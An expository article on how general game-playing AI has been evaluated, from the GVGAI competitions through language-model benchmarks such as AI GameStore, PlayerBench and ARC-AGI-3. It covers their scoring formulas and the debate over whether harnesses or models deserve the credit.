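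In 2014, entrants who modified the sample tree search did not improve its ranking. Some did much better in later years. MaastCTS2 made eight additions to standard Monte Carlo tree search, which raised its win rate from 31.0% to 48.4% over 60 games. The additions included reusing the previous search, detecting games without randomness and searching again for alternatives to losing moves.

Most other improvements helped in some games and had no effect or did harm in others. For example, repeating each action several times lets an agent look further ahead in the same thinking time. In a set of games with more realistic physics, this lowered the average win rate of Monte Carlo tree search, but in a few of the games the agent lost every time without it. YBCriber's search beat Monte Carlo tree search in many games but did worse in puzzles, where a slower version that considered pairs of facts worked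 better. In the two-player contests, tree search did better at cooperative games, and evolutionary methods did better at puzzles that needed one particular series of moves.

More thinking time also brought only marginal gains. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe an experiment that gave Monte Carlo tree search up to 30 times the usual budget, and the search improved mostly by losing less often rather than winning more. Perez-Liebana and Gaina ran 14 versions of three standard planning methods on 100 games, all with the same number of simulated steps per move. The versions won between 16% and 26% of their games, and most differences between neighbouring entries in the ranking were smaller than the margin of error.

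If no method is best everywhere, an agent can gain a lot by recognising what kind of game it is playing. YOLOBOT distinguished only between games with and without chance, and that was enough to win four contests. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that attempts to sort games into finer categories were less successful. Choosing from a list of methods works only if someone has put a suitable method on the list.

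### How much of the work the simulator does

Spyridon Samothrakis, who helped organise the 2014 contest, wrote ten years later with Soemers and Machlanski that the agents in such competitions "are not general in any sense" (*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, 2024). Their main argument is that the agents almost always have an easily accessible model of the game. Someone in an unfamiliar situation has to work out what their actions will do, but an agent with a perfect simulator can check before it acts. They think having the simulator solves "a massive chunk of the problem". General Game Playing is open to the same objection, because a program can build a perfect simulator from the rules it receives.

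The 2017 learning track gave agents no simulator, so YOLOBOT's developers replaced its tree search with a simple rule for approaching chosen objects. It did poorly, and they blamed their model for predicting the effects of collisions. Another agent learned an approximate simulator from play and used it to plan. It beat the best entry in that track but played far worse than the best planners that had the real simulator. It also did best on most of the hidden levels in the 2018 learning track, where DQN had been competitive on only one.

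The winning planners also relied on the simulator being accurate. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report a test of the 2014 and 2015 winners in which the simulator was sometimes wrong, the game did not always carry out the chosen action, or some actions reduced the score. YOLOBOT and Return42 handled the noise very badly because they planned exact paths. Simple sample agents rose to the top of the rankings, and Monte Carlo tree search was fairly robust. In a separate experiment, researchers edited games so that easy rewards led agents away from the best result. The rankings on these games differed significantly from those in the competition.

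GVGAI's founders wanted to prevent developers from adapting their programs to a particular game, so they used new games each time. LCU 14 finished last, which suggests that this worked, at least in the sense that rules for particular games didn't help. The top agents played ten unseen games without changes to their code, which no StarCraft or car-racing entry could have done.

Developers could still fit their agents to the family of games. JinJerry's developer drew general principles from the training set, such as collecting resources, heading for doors and exploring unvisited areas, and tuned their weights by testing on those games. These principles are much broader than rules written for Mario, but they rely on the next game also having resources and doors. JinJerry treated movable objects as threats and ran away from them, so it did very badly in Eggomania, where the player has to catch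 falling eggs. Perez-Liebana and Gaina acknowledge that researchers design features around the games they know.

Both sides are largely right, because they are answering different questions. GVGAI tested whether one program could plan in many games that its developer had not seen, and "not general in any sense" is too harsh for agents that managed this about half the time. Their failures in the other half show that planning is difficult even with a perfect simulator, since an agent still has to discover what is worth doing. But the planning contests did not test whether an agent could learn how an unfamiliar world works. The framework's own page, *General Video Game Artificial Intelligence (GVGAI)*, calls it "a precursor to today's broader efforts towards General Artificial Intelligence", a claim that needs this qualification for the planning track.

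Samothrakis and colleagues propose a harder test, in which the rules, rewards and available actions can change abruptly at any point. For example, the rook in a chess game might start moving like a bishop. In their suggested benchmark, agents trained on standard chess would first play variants with shuffled pieces or different boards, and then backgammon or poker. They would have no simulator, and only about five to ten demonstration games for each new set-up.

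They report no results on this benchmark, so it is unclear how well it would separate good agents from bad ones. The second step would also be hard for people. A chess player who had never seen poker would probably pick up the order of play from ten demonstrations, but not the full ranking of hands. Failing such a test would therefore be weak evidence that a system lacks the kind of generality people have.

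### Trained agents on new tasks

Competitions have also used held-out tasks to test agents that learn from experience rather than plan with a supplied simulator. These tasks varied a lot in how new they were.

In the Animal-AI Olympics of 2019, entrants trained agents to find food in a small three-dimensional arena. The hidden tests were based on animal experiments, and included reaching food behind a transparent barrier and remembering where it had rolled out of sight. The controls, objects and goal were the same as in training, so in one sense the tests were only new levels, but many required agents to grasp something they could do without in simpler arenas, such as that hidden objects still exist. Voudouris and colleagues (2022) later compared the two best entries with children aged 6 to 10. The children did about as well as the agents at basic navigation and significantly better on tests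 involving detours and hidden objects.

Google DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network trained on about 600 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling robots and captioning images. To test whether this training helped with new tasks, its developers held out four tasks, including the Atari game Boxing, and then trained the network further on demonstrations of each. In Boxing, a network that started from scratch did better than one with Gato's earlier training. The developers suspected this was because Boxing looked too different from the rest of the data.

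The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, also from 2022, gave a more encouraging result. Its developers trained one network on recordings of 41 Atari games and held out five others, including Pong and Space Invaders. After further training on a small amount of data from each new game, the network did better than agents trained from scratch. The held-out games used the same console and controls, and Atari has many mazes and shooters, so the network had probably seen similar games. In both experiments, the agents practised on the new game or trained on recordings of it before the test. The results therefore show how much earlier training speeds up learning, but not that an agent can play an unseen game straight away.

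SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind introduced in November 2025, comes closer to that stronger claim. It is built on the language model Gemini and follows instructions in three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind tested it in games it had not been trained to play, including the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft, and it completed more tasks in them than its predecessor.

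These worlds looked different from the training games and had their own menus and objects, but survival games share many conventions, such as gathering wood and crafting tools. Each task was also a single instruction rather than a whole game. SIMA 2 had not trained in Minecraft, but Gemini's training data almost certainly included a great deal of text about it.

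## Language models playing unfamiliar games

In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a 1996 role-playing game in which the player explores a large map and trains captured creatures to fight. The same model could also write essays and attempt any other game. A language model can start a new game without practice, whereas DQN needed weeks of play and a separate network for each Atari game.

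However, people have been writing guides to Pokémon Blue for almost thirty years, and Gemini's training data very likely included many of them. As with NetHack, the result is therefore poor evidence of how the model would handle an undocumented game.

AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* reports that Gemini also had help from a custom harness, repeated bizarre mistakes and was far slower than a human player. According to *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, an article from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, such harnesses also interpret the state of the game for the model, and performance drops sharply without them. A harness that turns the screen into a description of the map does part of the work of interpreting the image for the model. By September 2026, a model could do more of this work itself, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote its own harness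 before winning NetHack.

Language models can play a game poorly even after training on text about it. *Playing With AI* (2026) tested models on Zork, a text adventure from 1977 with many published walkthroughs. The models completed about 10% of the game on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 20%. Extended reasoning did not help. Zork has no graphics and waits for the player's input, so neither difficulty interpreting images nor slow responses can explain these results.

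### AI GameStore: a hundred rebuilt games

Ying and colleagues wanted games that people enjoy but whose exact form no model had seen, so they rebuilt popular ones. They took thousands of titles from the charts of Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, and kept those with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then picked games that suited short sessions and, unlike poker, didn't need specialist knowledge. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each of the 100 remaining games. A person played each version and asked for corrections, usually four or five times. The process took about half an hour per game.

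The team published 10% of the games and kept the rest private, which protects the code, but a model's training data may still include descriptions of the original games. People who compared clips of the new versions with clips of their originals rated the similarity of the mechanics at 86 out of 100, compared with 17 for unrelated games. A description of how an original works would therefore give a model useful information about how to play the new version.

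The 106 human participants each played ten games, for two minutes per game, so about eleven people played each one. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, played every game three times. They also had two minutes of game time, but the game paused after every second while they chose their next actions. Ying and colleagues scored each game as follows:

normalised score = clip(100 × model's score / human median, 1, 10,000)

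Clipping raises any result below 1 to 1 and lowers any result above 10,000 to 10,000. The overall score is the geometric mean of the 100 normalised scores, which is the hundredth root of their product. This stops a few huge scores from dominating, as they can in an ordinary average. The floor of 1 is necessary because a single zero would make the overall score zero.

The best model scored 8.5, where the human median is 100. The differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

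The models scored below 1% of the human median on 30 to 40% of the games, 10 to 30% on most of the others, and above the median on a few easy ones. A score of 8.5 therefore doesn't mean that the model typically got 8.5% as many points as a person. Suppose a model gets 20% of the human median on 65 games and nothing on the other 35. Its ordinary average is about 13, but its geometric mean is 7, and would be 3 if the floor were 0.1 instead of 1. A model that matched the human median on the 65 games but still got nothing on the other 35 would score only 20.

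The overall score therefore depends heavily on how often a model fails completely and on the floor, which Ying and colleagues could have set at a different value. A person who matched the median in nine games and scored zero in the tenth would get 63 overall. This way of averaging makes the gap between 8.5 and 100 look larger than most other averages would, but it doesn't come close to explaining all of it.

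To find out why the models did badly, three annotators rated how much each game required each of seven abilities. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves. They did about equally badly on games that needed little coordination, such as puzzles, so slow reactions were probably not the main problem. With the pauses included, the models took at least 12 times as long as people to play the same two minutes.

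### Models that are given the rules

Some researchers put a game's rules in the prompt so that the language model does not have to work out how the game behaves. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with games adapted from the General Video Game AI competition. At each step, the model receives the rules in English, a map made of text characters, a key to the map and its own position. It has no simulator, whereas the planners in the original competition had one but were not given the rules.

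GPT-4o-mini, a small model even for its time, won about 10% of the time across 118 games, and only half of its actions had any useful effect. Li and colleagues then compared six models on six of the games. DeepSeek-R1 won 50% of its attempts at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and 55% at Escape, but the models were generally less reliable than search programs and often misjudged where things were on the map.

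The models had no record of their previous moves, so the test could not show whether they learned from experience. Li and colleagues tried adding a history of play, but this raised costs without improving win rates much. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes Li's co-author Togelius on language models after he updated a long-running game benchmark, presumably this one: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." Li and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, several of them weak for their time, so the results are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

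In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the formal rules of 35 games from the General Game Playing competitions, a position and a move, and asked for the next position. A correct answer had to list every fact about the new position and nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 95.6% of the time.

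The model did less well at listing all the legal moves. Its list was complete and correct 84% of the time, but only 15% of the time in chess. After following five moves from the start of a game, it got the final position right 73% of the time. If it made errors independently at its one-move rate, it would get about 80% right, so accumulated small errors could explain most of the drop.

### What renaming the symbols revealed

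A model given a rule about a rook may be applying the rule or relying on what it learned in training about how rooks move. To distinguish these possibilities, Świechowski and colleagues repeated the five-move test after replacing every name in the rules except the rule language's keywords, which left the logic of each game unchanged. The table gives the share of final positions that each model got exactly right.

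| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 73% | 59% | 39% |
| Random strings of characters | 64% | 41% | 8% |
| Numbered terms ("term1", "term2") | 58% | 43% | 8% |
| Unrelated English words | 52% | 31% | 1% |

GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, relied on familiar names for most of its success. Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on them much less and still got more than half of the positions right when the names were misleading. Świechowski and colleagues describe the overall drop in performance as mild. That is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, especially on a second measure that gives credit for partly correct positions, but not for GPT-OSS 120B.

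Familiar names seem to help in more than one way. Unrelated words such as "chair" and "forest" lowered the share of correct positions the most, probably because their usual meanings interfered. Numbered terms have no such meanings, but they look alike and are easy to mix up. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop with numbered terms grew from 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten, which suggests that meaningful names also help a model keep track of a long calculation.

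Models can also follow assumptions about a game instead of its written rules. The rules of a game called Farmers left out the common-sense rule that a player who buys one commodity loses any other kind they hold, but the Gemini models applied it anyway. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, its answer identified the omission.

Renaming the pieces does not make chess a new game, since a model might recognise the structure of the rules. The results are still good evidence that by 2025 the best models could follow formal rules without relying entirely on familiar words. The study did not test whether the models could choose good moves.

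Keeping track of the position may be harder for a model than understanding the rules. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) describes a case study in which a program with an explicit simulator, built from text, won about 79% of its games against leading language models. It attributes the models' losses mainly to losing track of the game over many moves. This explanation fits the five-move results, but it rests on only one case study.

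### The claim that no AI can play an arbitrary new game

In 2026 Togelius and several colleagues published a paper arguing that game-playing AI is much less general than its record suggests. Agents trained by reinforcement learning overfit, and may fail when colours or positions on the screen change. Planners need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern games don't provide. Language models learn from text, which contains few records of what happens in a game after each action. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the paper's claim that when a language model faces a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure".

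The paper argues that people find new games easier because designers fit games to human common sense and players have years of experience with physical objects. Popular Science reports that one reinforcement learning agent needed about four million keyboard actions, or 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while a person usually masters even entirely new mechanics in under ten hours.

Togelius and his colleagues propose a test in which one system would have to play and win the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store. It could not train on them beforehand, and would get only as much playing time as a person needs, perhaps tens of hours per game. They write that researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this challenge.

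These are two separate claims, and the first is much easier to test. If a model is almost certain to fail at a game it hasn't seen, it should do badly even on a small web game with clear instructions.

### PlayerBench: fifty web games

In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues released PlayerBench, a test of language models, in November 2026. It consists of 287 tasks in 50 existing web games, such as building four towers in the strategy game Kingdom Rush. At each step the game pauses, and the model receives a screenshot, a record of its recent steps, the goal and a guide to the controls. It then chooses one action. The model has at most 100 steps per task and gets partial credit for reaching milestones.

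| Player | Average progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| People new to the games | 69.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 62.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model | 14.3% | 5.2% |
| The same model, trained on other games | 31.2% | 15.0% |

The best models made almost as much progress as the 15 human players. However, the humans had to play in real time, while the models had unlimited time before each action, which is a large advantage in an action game. The models were limited to 100 steps, though, which may have prevented them from completing some tasks.

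The leading models may also have been trained on material about some of the games. Jiang and colleagues kept all 50 games out of the data they used to train their own models, but could not remove them from the training data of GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Kingdom Rush is well known and has many online guides. Most of the 50 are probably more obscure, so memory alone is unlikely to explain an average of 60%.

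The small model's results are easier to interpret in this respect because Jiang and colleagues know what they added to its training. After they trained it on recordings from 518 other web games, its progress on PlayerBench more than doubled. It also improved from 30.0% to 53.1% on GameWorld, a separate set of 34 browser games. These gains are evidence that the model can play new games of a kind it had trained on.

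Some of that skill was basic. In a platform game called Give Up, how far the character jumps depends on how long the player holds a key. Before training, an even smaller Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters, almost never specified how long to hold a key and reached 12% progress. After training, it specified a duration for nearly half of its key presses and reached 93%. The original model may have understood the game well enough but been unable to work the controls.

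### How much of the failure is slowness

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, October 2026) directly measured the effect of time pressure, using 100 small games built by coding agents. Each game requires the player to act while the scene changes. In one, the player must type a code by clicking keys that drift and rotate. The researchers can run each game at normal speed, slow it down, or freeze it while the model thinks, without changing anything else about the task.

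GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 48% at a sixteenth of normal speed, 57% at a sixty-fourth, and 75% with the game frozen. Most of its failures at normal speed therefore came from being too slow. Extra thinking made almost no difference at normal speed because it also took time, but it helped a good deal once the game was frozen.

One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, passed 9 of 20 (45%) at normal speed. This figure is rough because it comes from one person and 20 games, but it is still five times Astra's result. There is no human result for frozen games, where people would presumably do better too. Copies of GPT-6 Astra also built and checked the games, which may have favoured Astra over other models.

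AI GameStore found that reaction time was not the main problem, which seems to conflict with these results. However, it paused its games every second, which removed most of the time pressure before the comparison began, and it tested older models. Speed is the main limit only for strong models. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model than Astra, passed only 30% of the real-time games even when they were frozen, averaged over all difficulty levels.

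"Almost certain failure" no longer fairly describes how the best models perform on small games that wait for their input, but it is still nearly accurate for Astra on fast games at normal speed.

### Models that write programs to play for them

Togelius and his colleagues regard programming as a kind of game that language models have effectively mastered, because it has clear rules and quick feedback. A model can use that skill to write a program that plays another game, so the model doesn't have to react in time itself.

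When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code, its pass rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. For the drifting keyboard, Astra wrote a script that compared the screen with pictures of the keys and clicked the right one within a fifth of a second. The script still had to find everything on the screen. That works for keys with fixed shapes but is much harder in a cluttered scene.

*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PlayScriptBench, a benchmark in which 13 models each wrote programs to play 16 games. Each program has one part that reads the screen and another that decides what to do, and the researchers can replace the first part with a correct version of their own. Qwen 3.6 Plus, the best of the 13, scored 0.60 with the researchers' screen-reading code and 0.05 with its own, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored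 0.26 and 0.01.

The games include Tetris, Snake and Pac-Man, whose rules all these models surely knew, so the collapse is a failure of perception. However, the researchers tried the replacement with only two models. They also left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-6 Astra, and gave each model only about five calls per game to get its program right.

PlayScriptBench scores are also relative. In each game, the worst result among the 13 models gets 0 and the best gets 1. In Flappy Bird, no model's program averaged more than one point, so an average of one point was enough for the top score. The scores therefore can't be compared with human scores.

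The programs that Jiang and colleagues used to test their web games did much better. They received the positions of visible objects directly from the game, and a coding agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, revised the programs after each failure. In a trial with 20 games, the programs solved 82 of 145 tasks. When the agent could not ask for extra information about what was on the screen or report faults in the game software, the programs solved 62. They ran in real time without calling a model, and cost about $11 per game to write.

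These results show that current models can work out a winning method for many small games, given feedback and a reliable view of the game. They are not evidence that a model could play an unfamiliar game as a person would, because a program that passes after many revisions has had a lot of practice, and one that receives object positions does not have to identify the objects visually.

### Learning how a game works

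It is harder to tell how often models fail because they haven't worked out the rules. Aggarwal and Welleck gave GPT-6 Luna a written rulebook for the games whose controls or mechanics a player normally has to discover, and its pass rate rose from 11.3% to 16.2%. The games were running at normal speed, where Luna was usually too slow to use what it knew, so the rulebook might have helped more with the games frozen.

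PlayerBench provides little evidence of how well language models play unfamiliar games, because it gives them a guide to the controls and a stated goal. ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test because it provides neither.

*PlayCraft* (Cheng, 2026) gives some evidence that a capable model can improve at a game over a few minutes of practice. GPT-6.1 Sol played ten small games, making ten attempts of up to a minute at each and writing down lessons between attempts. Another agent then used the model's reports to redesign the games so that practice would help more. At the model's highest setting, its improvement from early to late attempts was 21.9 percentage points larger in the redesigned games than in the originals, compared with only 2.7 points at its lowest setting. However, the redesigned games were tailored to this model.

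Commercial games are a harder test. Cheng cites results in which GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks in the team battle game League of Legends and 9 of 20 multi-step tasks in Minecraft. Both games are very well documented, and each task covered only part of a game. Togelius and his colleagues would give a system tens of hours with each of a hundred commercial games and expect it to win them. A PlayerBench attempt ends after at most 100 actions, so even a perfect score would not test their second claim.

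## ARC-AGI-3: from under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months

The games in PlayerBench come with a stated goal and a guide to the controls. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize) left out both when it launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. It can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, and the game waits until the agent acts. ARC Prize tells a language model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to give its answer. The model has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

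ARC Prize set up its own studio to make the games. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and rely on ideas that nearly everyone shares, such as the idea that objects persist, fall and collide. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Each game opens with an easy level that introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

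Anyone can play the 25 public games, which have 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models through their providers' servers, and 55 private games for a competition in which entries run offline. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, says that the hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately share few mechanics with them. ARC Prize wanted to prevent practice on similar puzzles, which it thinks inflated scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2. The semi-private games carry a small risk of leaking because a provider's servers receive every game its model plays.

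### What "humans score 100%" means

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human score means that at least two people had solved each game, not that a typical person would score 100%. François Chollet wrote on Hacker News that between two and eight of the ten testers finished each game, usually five or more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set.

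### The efficiency score

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent by how few actions it needs compared with people who are also new to the game. The score for level l is

S(l) = min(1.15, h(l) / a(l))²

where a(l) is the number of actions the agent took and h(l) is the human baseline. To get the baseline, ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed the level by number of actions and takes the upper median, which is third place if four or five people completed it. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason or run its own programs for as long as it likes between moves.

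Later levels count for more. If a game has n levels and the agent completes the first k, its score for the game is the smaller of two fractions:

E = min( Σₖ l / Σₙ l , Σₖ l · S(l) / Σₙ l )

Here Σₖ adds up levels 1 to k, and Σₙ adds up all n levels. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games. Suppose that an agent completes four levels of a five-level game:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
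|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 7.06 and the weights to 15, so the agent gets 47% for the game. It used only 30% more actions than the baseline on the levels it completed. Even if it had been faster than people on all four of those levels, it could not have scored above 10/15, or 67%, because it did not complete the last level.

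The technical report is inconsistent about the bonus for speed. Its text gives a maximum of 115% per level, but its formula squares the ratio after capping it at 1.15, which gives 132%. A game's total can't exceed 100% either way, so the difference affects only how much a fast level can make up for a slow one.

To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn only about 4%. But levels must be completed in order, so a model stopped on level 2 also loses its chance at the later levels, even if it was about to work out how to play.

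momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, called the comparison with people "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to get a striking result. Chollet replied to similar complaints that the formula adapts a standard measure from robot navigation and is meant to discount brute force. The criticism of the headline is fair, because the 100% and the 0.26% were not the same kind of average. But the squaring can't explain why the models scored so low. With the five-times limit, every completed level earns about 4% or more, so a model that scores under 1% must have failed to complete most of the levels.

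ARC Prize also made the scoring more lenient within a month of launch. The original scoring used the second-best person on each level as the baseline and gave no credit for beating it. The change probably explains much of the difference between the 0.26% in the announcement and the 0.51% reported later for March.

### The scores by date

These are ARC Prize's official results, which it takes from the semi-private set:

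| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The first two scores come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% in May. A model had reached 100% by 18 November, when TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) appeared, so almost all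 of the progress took place in about six months.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves.

### What the adapter preserves

Language models of this kind reason privately before they answer. In the standard harness, a model can leave itself notes in its answers, but it loses the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI found in July that the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. That is room for only about 40 grids, at one character for each of a grid's 4,096 cells. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, so a model that took as many would lose the level's first grids before finishing it.

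The low scores had puzzled OpenAI because GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only images. It had also beaten a randomly generated challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. OpenAI therefore changed two settings. It kept the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, and it replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

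OpenAI had no need to design these settings for the benchmark, because it already used both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. ARC Prize's "provider adapter" for GPT-6 Astra does the same two things. The results, with the approximate cost of each run, depended on how much reasoning the model was set to do:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, adapter |
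|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra finished the games in fewer actions. It also raised the score by 24 points in the standard harness, presumably because the model has to work the game out again at every move there and benefits from thinking harder each time. With the adapter, more reasoning barely changed the score.

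Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". Preserved reasoning alone does not easily explain this, since there should have been little reasoning to preserve. The longer history may have mattered more at that setting, or the model may have been able to run code. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) lists Astra's adapter run on the public games among systems that execute code, although ARC Prize's definition of the adapter mentions only preserved reasoning and compaction.

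Constantin also points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement. But Constantin's headline overstates the adapter's effect. With OpenAI's two settings, Sol had scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, so the adapter could not have produced 99.9% on the harder ones without a much better model.

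### Outside harnesses and the public games

Before Astra, other developers had approached 100% on the public games by giving existing models more elaborate software. Zeng and colleagues reported 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol with their Schema harness, and about 99% for a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reported an increase in Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1%.

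Schema makes the model turn each game into a program. The model decides which shapes are objects and which of their properties matter, then writes code that predicts what each action will do. The harness checks these predictions against everything that has happened in the game, and the model corrects the code where it was wrong. Once the code is reliable, the model can use it to search for a winning series of moves.

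In effect, the model builds the kind of simulator that the General Video Game AI competition gave its planners. Simulated moves don't count as actions, so this method suits the scoring rule. *Algebraic World Model* reports that a system called Memento 3 scored 100 on all 25 public games with fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline. The paper's own system scored 100 on 23 of them.

These scores are weak evidence of general ability. The developers reported most of the scores themselves and could study the games in advance. Zeng and colleagues also reran any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or a higher setting, and kept the better result. To show how little a score on the public games proves, ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

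The technical report describes a more informative test, in which researchers built harnesses while looking at only three public games and ARC Prize then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another, it scored 0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that success on games the designers had seen does not carry over to games they hadn't. The 97.1% score also showed that the model could make sense of the grids, so an inability to read the input does not fully explain its failures.

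### The offline competition

ARC Prize's annual competition tested specially built systems on hidden games. Entries had nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access, so they could not call the leading commercial models. Developers had to publish their code to win a prize. ARC Prize reported that the leader at the end of June, a system from Tufa Labs, ran a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which played by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made the model perform worse. The third-placed entry included several components for choosing between candidate moves, but scored best with all of them switched off. Its developer also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the hidden ones.

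Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% in the final results of 4 December, but that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Alexis Fox and colleagues, whose searchable game log had also helped models play NetHack, won the best paper prize. In the separate contest for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the winning score rose to 91.25%, from 24.03% the year before.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong system, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Despite its name, that leaderboard also uses hidden games. No single component explained the score. The system tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Its language model has 176 billion parameters, so Frieder had to compress it heavily to fit the hardware.

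These results are much better evidence than the scores on public games. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on hidden games in the standard harness. Five months later, open models that fit on one processor scored about 73% on a similar hidden set, and no provider could have seen the games. ARC Prize's early finding that harnesses did not transfer to unseen games therefore no longer held, at least within ARC-AGI-3. But the developers had spent months preparing for this kind of game, much as JinJerry's developer had for arcade games with doors and resources.

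### Which score belongs to the model

ARC Prize wants to measure what a model can do when nobody has prepared it for the task. The people it tested were not briefed and used no tools. If each developer supplied a different harness, the scores would partly reflect the work that went into the harness. ARC Prize therefore gives every model the same prompt and interface, and lists results from custom harnesses on a separate leaderboard whose scores it does not normally check.

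OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with its settings, and that the settings should be the ones people use. It trains its models to solve problems with their earlier reasoning available. Removing that reasoning after every move puts them in a situation they were not trained for and that ChatGPT users rarely encounter.

OpenAI has the better argument about what a model can do. The human testers could remember what they were thinking a move earlier, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning makes the comparison with people less fair. ARC Prize objected mainly to harnesses that contain strategies for its games, and an adapter that only keeps and summarises the conversation contains none. The technical report even predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in the providers' own products. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which is more useful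 than publishing either alone.

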